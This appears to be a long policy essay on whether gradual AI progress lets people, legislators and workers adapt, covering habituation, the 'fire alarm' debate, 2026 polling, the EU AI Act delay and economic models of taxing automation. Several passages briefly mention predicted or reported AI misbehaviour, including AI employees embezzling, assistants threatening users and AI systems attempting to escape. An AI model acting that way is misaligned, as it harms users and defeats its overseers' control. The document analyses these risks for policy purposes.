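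AI also produces more distinct events than slow warming does. Companies launch models on particular days, and a break-in makes headlines. Moore and colleagues studied only average temperatures and thought that people might get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily. AI accidents are more like those disasters than like a change in average temperature.

AI's progress is also harder to notice than a warming climate. Everybody feels a hot day, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can't tell from those conversations that the latest model is better at designing viruses. She can miss the change completely even if she hasn't become habituated to it and her baseline hasn't shifted.

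People no longer talking about AI may also be a good sign. Teachers at a school that has redesigned its exams may have stopped arguing about chatbots because the new exams solved the problem. Extreme heat, by contrast, keeps making people miserable even after they stop talking about it.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

Even people who notice a danger may wait for others to react first. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) bases this worry on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students completed questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. A student alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student was trying to look calm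 while checking the others, who were doing the same.

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially safe to leave. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, but when the alarm rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that no sign of AGI will ever serve as a clear alarm, because people can always dispute what a sign means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Experts close to a breakthrough can also misjudge how soon it will come. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. On this view, people who wait until the danger is obvious to everyone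 will act too late.

He expected heads of major AI groups to keep dismissing fears of extinction until very near the end, but by September 2026 several of them were calling for slower development. That counts against his forecast unless the end is near. He was right that people would keep disputing the signs, as they did with that month's warnings.

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that people need an alarm. In her reply, she pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms (Grace, 2021). In one filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks groups usually become concerned in small steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and the rest adjust. Fear of embarrassment slows this but rarely stops it.

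Grace's examples include the ozone layer and early genetic engineering, where a few worried scientists gradually persuaded others without any single event that convinced everyone. She said she knew some of these cases only slightly. The restrictions in both cases also threatened much smaller commercial interests than AI restrictions would. Still, the examples show that a society can act on disputed evidence, which Yudkowsky's argument makes sound almost impossible.

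Her most useful point is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set off the siren and what everyone should then do. People who write such a rule long before an emergency don't have to worry about looking frightened. A fixed trigger also prevents a shifting baseline, because it stays the same while people's sense of normal changes. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a similar system for AI. According to its *Q&A* (2026), its researchers would track signs that people are losing control of AI systems and report them to policymakers before it is too late to act.

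### Whether failures of weaker systems work as warnings

A more direct reply to Yudkowsky is that weaker systems will fail in public and frighten people into acting. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *AI fire alarm scenarios*, expected AI employees to embezzle money and AI assistants to threaten their users, with "periodic high-profile blow-ups". In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that the first critical attempt at alignment has to succeed, but argued that researchers can learn from earlier failures. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that visible but survivable failures now look more likely than early AI safety writers assumed, partly because AI systems' abilities are uneven.

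The events of 2026 support Christiano's prediction that failures would come early and in public. It is less clear whether people treat them as warnings. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, said that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Two engineers can look at the same incident and disagree about whether it is a sign of disaster or a small bug with an easy fix.

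Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect habituation to weaken the warnings too. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book, they predict that AI systems trying a little harder to escape won't be news, and that a more competent attempt later will be an old story. So far this looks too pessimistic, since the warnings of September 2026 drew wide attention even after the Hugging Face break-in. Opinion barely moved, though, so either people weren't surprised or they didn't think the news changed much.

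A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, gives eight conditions that an event must meet to prompt an effective response. It has to be likely, early enough to be useful, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a workable policy has to be ready. The post argues for an immediate halt to AI development, so it has a motive to discourage waiting, but the conditions are sensible and explain some past reactions:

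- In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but it caused fuel shortages and panic buying across the American Southeast, and the White House became involved.
- Police drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused only regional outrage. Armed robots have spread in such small steps that no single day stood out.
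- A pandemic that someone created with AI would be shocking and sudden, but investigators might never prove AI's role, and governments might respond by buying more AI to detect the next one.

Covid-19 is the usual example of a warning that failed. Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) argues that if a pandemic that killed millions couldn't get governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, a smaller AI disaster won't get them to restrain a far more profitable industry. Commenters gave examples of governments acting strongly, including their responses to the 11 September attacks and the Y2K computer bug, and the tracking of asteroids. One failure is weak evidence about governments in general. But the attacks and the Y2K bug each came on a particular day, and AI risk may never arrive that way.

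### Seeing every step and still losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control even if they noticed and understood every change. Its scenario requires neither an AI system that rebels nor a sudden jump in capability.

One argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions that use it will outcompete those that don't, and will have less reason to respond to what people want. The effects reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for rules that favour it, and AI-made news and entertainment can make the change seem natural.

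For example, more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2024 came from individual income and payroll taxes, so the government had a strong financial interest in keeping citizens healthy, educated and employed. If a few companies that run AI systems gradually came to provide most of the revenue, that interest would weaken, but no single year's budget would look like the moment when citizens lost their influence.

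Sensible people would defend each step. A bank manager who lets AI approve loans knows what she is doing, and knows that her competitors have already done the same. If she refused, she would lose customers and the process would continue. Better information can't solve this problem, because no person or company can stop the process just by noticing it. Stopping it would take an agreement that also binds competitors.

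The argument is weaker where people keep formal power. People who no longer work can still vote, and shareholders can still replace a board. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, some people will keep control, and the danger is that they will be too few. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that formal rights have lasted partly because governments needed people's cooperation. That is plausible, but nobody can test it until governments need that cooperation much less.

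### What AI opinion data say

Under simple habituation, concern about AI should fall as people get used to it. Nationally, concern in Pew's surveys has stayed level since 2023, which is decent evidence against habituation across the whole country. But it fell among people aged 50 to 64, as habituation would predict. Gallup's measure of perceived harm also fell for two years before rising again, perhaps because people got used to chatbots and then reacted to something new.

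Unchanging public concern is much weaker evidence against a shifting baseline. If AI improves at a steady rate and people compare it with the AI of a few years ago, they will perceive the same amount of change each year and could stay equally worried, however powerful AI becomes. If progress speeds up, their concern should rise. Pew's wording may encourage this comparison because its question refers to the "increased" use of AI.

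A simpler explanation for the flat line is that many people's worry doesn't depend on what current AI can do. Surveys of worry can't show whether this is true, because they don't test what people know. Pew came closer in December 2022, when it asked 11,004 Americans to recognise six everyday uses of AI, such as spam filters and product recommendations. Only 30% got all six right. But the survey didn't test whether people knew what the strongest systems could do.

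Gallup's comparisons of AI with people are more relevant. The share of Americans who think AI is worse than a person at driving or giving medical advice has fallen only modestly since 2023, despite AI's rapid progress. But informed people can disagree about how well AI does these tasks.

A better test would be to ask the same people every few months whether the best AI systems can do specific tasks, such as finding a serious flaw in widely used software, and compare the answers with what the systems had done by then. Researchers could then estimate how many months it takes for most people to learn of a new capability. If that delay is longer than the time between generations of AI, the public will be reacting to systems that companies have already replaced.

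## From public concern to laws and rules

In July 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to a YouGov poll that Vox reported. More than three years later, Congress had passed no law requiring companies to slow down or to test their most powerful systems. Much of the case for gradual exposure depends on public concern leading to rules in time.

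### Slower, paused or stopped

Recent polls show that Americans favour caution, but the share who do varies from poll to poll. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers one by The Economist and YouGov. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the answers to another question in September's Politico poll. Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac asked about the pace of AI in the same month.

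| Poll | Date in 2026 | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | May | Whether AI is moving too fast | 71% too fast |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
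| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Four options for what AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow development and 30% wanted them to stop, a total of 77%, while only 48% chose a pause in the Politico poll. Quinnipiac let respondents choose slowing down without stopping, but Public First made them choose between a pause and carrying on. If both samples held the same views, and everyone who would stop development also chose the pause, then the other 18 points came from the 47% who would only slow down. That means about 38% of that group would accept a pause if they had to choose.

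In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly a third of respondents didn't take a side. Among those who did, 81% thought slowing down would be good.

Demand for a slowdown has probably not grown much since 2023. The 72% support found that year is close to Quinnipiac's 77%, and Quinnipiac also gave people the option of stopping development. Americans seem to have wanted slower development before most of them had used a chatbot.

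Europeans and Canadians gave similar answers. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), Public First surveyed over two thousand people in each of six countries and found that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 31% to 40% favoured continuing.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that support for regulation was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about AI. Political ideology and trust in government made no difference. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, heavy users of AI were only slightly less likely than non-users to say the US government had done too little to regulate it (63% compared with 71%).

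### When the question names an alternative or a cost

Support for strict measures depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026, a group that favours regulation surveyed 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. At least 42% of voters therefore chose a ban only when the alternative was no regulation.

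The institute made "no regulation" easy to reject, because that option left users responsible for anything illegal. Even so, a campaigner could truthfully report that voters prefer a ban by three to one, and an industry lobbyist that they reject one by the same margin.

Mentioning lost benefits seems to matter less. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would make companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Politico found less support for caution than the other polls when it weighed a complete pause against "significant benefits", but some people would reject a complete pause even if the benefits weren't mentioned.

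The prospect of China taking the lead changes more minds. In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people the same question before and after they considered that threat. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, though 50% still preferred limits. Some people may have changed their answer because the second question was clearly leading.

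Later polls put the trade-off to voters directly, and caution won each time:

- In December 2025, eight in ten voters told Fox News that they favoured careful development, while two in ten wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.
- In April 2026 a majority wanted stricter rules even if the lead went to China, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
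- In September, 73% told Reuters and Ipsos that safe and responsible development mattered more, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world, The Straits Times reported.

CBS News found in September that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. These wishes are compatible only if China slows down too, or if the United States can slow down somewhat and still move faster than China.

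The China argument has the most support in the president's party. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead. Nearly half of Trump voters told Public First that the country shouldn't fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. President Trump rejects a slowdown for the same reason, so he has the support of much of his party, whatever most Americans want.

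### AI in the November midterms

Legislators have more reason to act on an opinion if people vote on it, and AI has ranked low among American voters' concerns. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, placing it 11th of 16 issues, compared with 84% for the economy. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last of 13 issues they cared about.

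The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites other polls. In an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, less than 1% of the electorate considered AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Voters polled by Gallup ranked AI and data centres 10th of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. Cato is a libertarian think tank wary of regulation, but the numbers come from independent pollsters.

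AI appears much more important in other polls. In Ohio, 55% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and the figures for Texas and Mississippi were similar. The results differ because voters can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important, which is usually the economy.

These results give little sign that the warnings of September 2026 made AI a more important issue to voters. In early summer, 6% put AI among their top two issues. October's question allowed only one answer, so its figure of less than 1% doesn't show a fall, but a large rise should have been visible.

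Voters did act on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Most local ballot measures to restrict them passed, 21 of them in Ohio. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built nearby. A data centre needs land, water and a permit, so residents know which official to pressure, but there is no such official for a model that a company trains in another state.

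Some of this opposition may be about AI itself. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative was to allow them without any rules for AI, but only 38% would do so if the alternative came with safety standards and help for workers. If people are using planning votes to object to AI, those votes are a poor substitute for what they want, because blocking a data centre in Ohio does not make any AI system safer and companies can build elsewhere.

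### Parties, money and the question of who decides

Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted Republicans and 39% trusted neither (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found almost the same split.

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg center, thinks this offers "real potential rewards" to a party that can convince the public it has the right approach. But a party that may not get credit for a law has less reason to spend time on it, especially when voters care more about prices.

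Opponents of regulation, meanwhile, care a great deal. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often organises better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. If 64% of voters think AI is moving too fast but only one in a hundred would change their vote over it, a legislator who ignores them risks at most one vote in a hundred, while a well-funded campaign against her could lose her more votes than that.

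Groups for and against AI regulation spent about $60 million on a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was one of the AI industry's main targets, lost. Other legislators may take his loss as a warning, even though candidates lose primaries for many reasons and his side had money too.

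People also disagree about who should write the rules. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure. In a Fox News poll that offered more choices, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% chose state governments, 24% chose Congress and 11% chose the president. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% wanted rules for AI safety and security, but 54% thought the government should write them and 53% thought companies should write them together.

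This confusion helps those who prefer no rules. A company can tell state legislators that AI needs a single national law and tell Congress that it is too early for one, and many voters will agree with each argument.

### Steady pressure and sudden shocks

Political scientists have two standard accounts of when policy changes. In the first, politicians gradually follow public opinion. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) examined several hundred changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the change in opinion was large.

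In the second account, little happens until an event forces an issue onto the agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls such events "focusing events". They are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials do. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had failed for about 15 years to agree on an oil spill law, then passed one within 17 months of the spill, partly because legislators already had bills from the earlier attempts.

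Steady pressure explains state action on AI better than sudden shocks do. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws that make developers of the most powerful models more open about safety. Public opinion wasn't the only cause, since Anthropic supported the laws in all three states. Legislators across the country introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and thirty states have laws against election deepfakes.

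Public opinion may also be better at blocking laws than at passing them. In 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's main budget bill (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025). A year later, only 16% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute said they would bar states from regulating AI. Powerful state officials also opposed the ban, so public opinion doesn't fully explain its removal.

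The shocks of July to September 2026 led to much activity in Washington but no binding federal rules. In September, the major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. The companies could do this within weeks, faster than any legislature could act, but they can break the accord without breaking the law. In June, voters had preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%.

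Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the far stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that could lead to it, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. It is also stricter than most voters' first choice, since many prefer safety standards to a ban. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

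It is too early to say that the shocks failed. The House was in recess until November, and Democrats have since won control of both chambers, although Trump can still veto what they pass. If Congress responded to the Hugging Face break-in as quickly as it did to the oil spill, a law would take until December 2027.

By then, AI could be very different. According to the AI Policy Institute, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. At the slower rate, the growth over *m* months is:

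growth = 2^(*m*/7)

Over 17 months, that is a factor of about 5.4. Oil tankers changed very little while Congress wrote its law, so a rule that suited the *Exxon Valdez* still suited the tankers of 1990. A law about AI agents could be out of date by the day it takes effect, even if legislators work as fast as they ever do.

### Europe's extra time

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and later postponed part of it, which makes it a useful test of what institutions do with more time. The Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into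 Force* (2026).

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, explaining that the technical standards for complying with the rules weren't ready and that many countries hadn't yet chosen authorities to enforce them. It also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses. Digital-rights groups such as European Digital Rights called the wider package a rollback of protections. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the safeguards the EU had promised against faulty hiring software.

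The Commission was right that companies can't follow unfinished standards. But it had asked for those standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025. The institutions had already had about three years when the EU moved the deadline because the work was behind. Supporters of gradual exposure tend to assume that institutions will use whatever time they get, but these institutions used only part of it.

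Public demand doesn't explain the delay either. Dnews' *Ο φόβος για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη σαρώνει τον πλανήτη* reports that the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI, planning huge investments in computing power and encouraging more businesses to use the technology. Then, in September, about half of those polled in its largest countries wanted a pause. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed the calls for slower development and invited the main AI companies to talks. Apart from France's Mistral, the EU has almost no frontier model developers of its own to slow down.

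The delay is weaker evidence about existential risk, because the postponed duties mostly concern ordinary uses of AI. The Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. EU lawmakers can also act faster when a harm is narrow and easy to recognise. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

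The extra time will have been worthwhile if, by December 2027, the standards exist and each country has an authority that can enforce them. A second postponement would suggest that the EU lacks something other than time, such as enough technical staff or the political will to impose costs on its own companies.

### Writing rules before the risks are clear

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lawmaking is too slow for AI. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, he writes, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses.

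In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. He thinks this is why Anthropic didn't ask for stricter laws sooner. Instead, it supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Legislators could then use that evidence to write more precise rules.

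Amodei thinks the evidence now exists, above all in Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. He wants the United States to regulate the most powerful models as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

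He says that the first government actions are at least a year behind the technology, yet he also says that policy should deal with the dangers emerging now and not get ahead of itself. If rules take years to pass, rules written for today's dangers will arrive too late.

A permanent regulator would partly solve this, because it could test each new model without waiting for a new law, just as aviation officials can certify a new aircraft. But Amodei would limit the power to block models to his four risks, to prevent political abuse. Congress would have to act again before the regulator could block models over a fifth kind of risk. His proposal would also regulate Anthropic, which can afford the tests more easily than a small competitor can.

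Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposed another way to save time. He argued that AI companies should develop safety practices the way they develop products, by releasing early versions and improving them as they learn. He pointed to "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain protections if its models reach a certain level of ability. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published early versions, which they described as preliminary. Other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, so he thought rough commitments were better than waiting for good ones. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

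He accepted that governments can't easily work this way. Each change to a law starts a new political fight, and it is hard to take powers back from an agency. He suggested several kinds of law that would hold up better as knowledge improves:

- Legislators could make companies publish risk management practices that meet some general requirements, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies.
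- A new institute could hire experts and publish advice without any power to enforce it. Legislators could strengthen or weaken it later, depending on how well it did.
- A liability law could set out who can sue over actual or imminent harm, and let courts judge each case.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois are closest to the first idea. So far, they are also the main binding American rules for the most powerful models, which is some evidence that modest laws can pass even when more ambitious ones have not.

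The comparison with products doesn't hold when a company revises its commitments. Customers complain if an app gets worse, so its maker has a reason to fix it. If a company weakens a safety commitment because the commitment is slowing it down, the people who bear the extra risk may never notice. Anthropic's first revision made its policy more flexible, for example, and an outsider can't easily tell whether that was an improvement. Karnofsky suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their commitments and whether the companies resolve the questions they left open, but critics also need to know whether each change makes a commitment stronger or weaker. California's law helps by requiring a large developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework to publish the new version within 30 days and explain why it made the change.

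## The pace of automation and the time workers need

Workers, like legislators, may not have enough time to adapt to AI. Someone whose job disappears has to find another, retrain or get by until retirement, and most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Losing jobs over two years can do far more damage than losing the same number over ten, but forecasts usually focus on the eventual total.

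### A 30% cut in ten years or in two

Suppose insurers employ 100,000 claims clerks, and AI will eventually let them manage with 70,000. Every year 4% of the clerks leave anyway, to retire or take other work. If an occupation shrinks by a share *s* over *T* years at a steady rate, its yearly decline is:

*g* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/*T*)

If insurers cut their clerical staff by 30% over ten years, the number of clerks falls by about 3.5% a year. Each year 4% of clerks leave on their own, so the insurers don't need to dismiss anyone. If they make the same cut over two years, the number falls by about 16% a year, and they have to dismiss roughly 12% of their clerks each year.

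If a share *d* of workers leave each year, the shortest period in which departures alone can absorb the cut is:

*T* = ln(1 − *s*) / ln(1 − *d*)

Here that is 8.7 years. For a 60% cut it would be 22 years, about half a career.

Avoiding dismissals has a cost, which falls on people who never got the job:

| Path | Clerks dismissed | New clerks hired over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No decline | 0 | 40,000 |
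| 30% over ten years | 0 | 4,200 |
| 30% over two years | 22,700 | 22,400 |

After the fast cut, the insurers stop hiring for two years and then resume replacing everyone who leaves. During the slow cut, they leave almost nine in ten vacancies unfilled over a decade. The slow cut therefore spares 22,700 clerks from dismissal, but it removes about 18,000 openings, most of which would have gone to young people.

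It is probably better for automation to reduce hiring than to put existing workers out of a job. A school-leaver who can't become a claims clerk can train for something else, while a clerk of 50 who is laid off loses the value of 25 years' experience. But this is true only if some other occupation is hiring. If AI shrinks most office work at once, the school-leaver will have the same problem wherever she applies.

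Employers also adjust hiring first. If the occupation shrank by only 1% a year, the insurers would need a quarter fewer recruits and would not dismiss anyone.

### Import competition, routine work and telephone operators

The standard example of a fast shock is the growth in American imports from China, which tripled within a few years. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) cites research finding that, between 1992 and 2007, the average worker in industries that competed with those imports lost half a year's earnings relative to workers in unexposed industries.

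*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, found that Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, yet the places it had hit hardest still had lower employment and incomes in 2019. Few people had moved away, and most of the factory job losses lowered the local employment rate because people stopped working instead of finding other jobs nearby.

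The automation of routine jobs, such as data entry and welding, was slower. According to another study that Lehr and Restrepo cite, Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% behind similar workers in pay by 2007. So slow change also hurts people, even when they have two decades to react.

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that Chinese import competition left affected workers 9.5% to 12% worse off, while routine automation left affected workers 1% to 3% worse off. The difference may not be due only to speed, because import competition closed whole factories in towns with few other employers, while routine jobs existed almost everywhere.

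A national average can also hide how suddenly change reaches a particular worker. Between 1920 and 1940 the American telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of its network, one city at a time. The process took decades across the country, but each exchange switched over at once. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that ten years after the switch, women who had been operators were more likely than similar women to have stopped working or to be in worse-paid jobs. Young women who came of age after the switch were employed as often as before, because office and service jobs had grown.

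In that case, automation hurt existing workers but not newcomers, the reverse of the slow path in the clerks' example. Growth in other jobs protected the newcomers, while the slow national timetable did little to help an operator whose own exchange was mechanized overnight.

### Slowing automation to help displaced workers

Economists have modeled how fast a society should adopt a technology that makes most people richer but hurts some along the way. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the economy is a set of islands, each representing an occupation or industry. All workers start out equal. Then a technology arrives that can do the work on some islands, and it gets cheaper every year. Wages on those islands fall to match its cost, while wages elsewhere rise. Workers leave the disrupted islands at a constant rate *α*, so a share *e*^(−*αt*) of the original workers remains after *t* years.

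A government that cannot identify and compensate the losers directly can tax the technology. At each moment, the best tax rate is:

*τ* = Σ (wages / spending on the technology) × (*χ*/*χ̄* − 1) × (−*ε*)

The sum runs over all the islands. *χ* is the value of an extra dollar to an island's workers, and *χ̄* is the average value to everyone. The last term, *ε*, is the percentage change in the island's wage when firms use 1% more of the technology. So the tax should be high when the technology lowers wages a lot, when the workers who lose out are short of money, and when many of them haven't yet moved, and it falls to zero once they all have.

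Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 2.7% of routine workers moved out of disrupted occupations each year. At that rate, three-quarters would still be in those occupations after ten years, and half after 26 years. For workers facing Chinese competition, the rate was 1.8%. In practice, workers will leave somewhat faster, because the model leaves out retirement, but these periods are still very long compared with the gap between two generations of AI.

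On these estimates, the best tax on automation would have been 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, falling to about 1% by 2020 on the fastest schedule. This tax would have eliminated the routine workers' losses. A similar tax on Chinese imports would have helped much less, leaving the affected workers up to 9% worse off.

Lehr and Restrepo also apply the model to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% over two years starting in 1990. They calculate that Colombia should have kept a quarter of the original tariffs until 2000. The rapid cut would have been right only if about 20% of workers in protected industries could change industries each year, and Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 3% did.

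Most surprisingly, they find no gain from slower technological progress in either American case, even if the government never taxes the technology. Suppose a firm would save just one dollar by replacing a clerk with software. A small tax would stop it, so the economy would lose one dollar and the clerk would keep her wage. Firms with much bigger savings would pay the tax and automate anyway, and the government could share out the revenue. If the software were worse instead, every firm would lose, even those with the most to save, and the government would collect no revenue.

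In this model, faster progress is always better if the right tax is in place, because the government can slow adoption as much as it likes. This seriously weakens the case for slowing AI development for workers' sake. The model leaves out accidents and extinction, so the result doesn't apply to slowing development to avoid them.

The tax also becomes unnecessary if the government can pay the right people directly, but governments have been bad at this. The United States has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, but its payments rose by less than a cent for every dollar of pay that workers lost to Chinese competition. A tax can also discourage people from leaving a declining occupation, so where workers respond strongly to pay, the government should phase it out sooner and may even need to subsidise the technology for a while.

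### Workers who can't borrow

Lehr and Restrepo's argument depends on wanting to help those who lose from automation. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar policy conclusion without that assumption. Their model has two occupations, and firms can automate only one. Displaced workers wait for a chance to move, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and are permanently less productive afterwards because some of their skills don't transfer. They can also borrow little or nothing against their future pay.

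Consider a clerk whose income drops from $40,000 to $30,000 for three years while she changes occupation and then recovers. If she could borrow, she would spread the loss over many years. She can't, so an extra dollar during those three years is worth much more to her than one later. (Under a common assumption, in which a dollar's value is inversely proportional to spending, it is worth a third more.) Her former employer values money over time at the ordinary interest rate and ignores her difficulty. The firm automates too much when:

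*e*^(−*ρt*) *u*′(*c*ₜ) / *u*′(*c*₀) < *Q*ₜ

The left side of the formula is what the displaced worker would give up today for a dollar *t* years from now, and *Q*ₜ is what the firm would give up. *u*′(*c*) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who spends *c*, and *ρ* measures impatience. Slower automation raises the worker's income in the early years, when she needs it most.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed version to American data. Without any policy, automation took 16 years to get halfway. The best policy extended this to 22 years, using a tax that began at about 5%, rose to 7% over a decade and had almost disappeared by year 25.

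The delay gives workers in the automated occupation the equivalent of 0.80% more spending, while other workers lose 0.19% and future generations lose 0.08%. The total gain is small, at 0.20%, but giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 each.

As in the islands model, the case for delay disappears if governments can get enough money to displaced workers, and it weakens if those workers can borrow or change jobs quickly. The case for delay also lasts only until the transition ends. In *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017), which presented an earlier model, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles likewise favoured taxing robots only while the current generation of routine workers was still working.

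In practice, tax policy often encourages automation. Beraja and Zorzi note that American taxes favour automation over other investment, though South Korea has reduced its tax credits for automation.

Both of the main models assume that workers can move into occupations that are not automated and that pay more because of the technology. Advanced AI might leave few such occupations. Extra time to retrain does little for an accountant if the job she retrains for disappears too. The models also draw on routine automation, which took decades, so their tax rates are a poor guide for a technology that could transform an occupation in two years.

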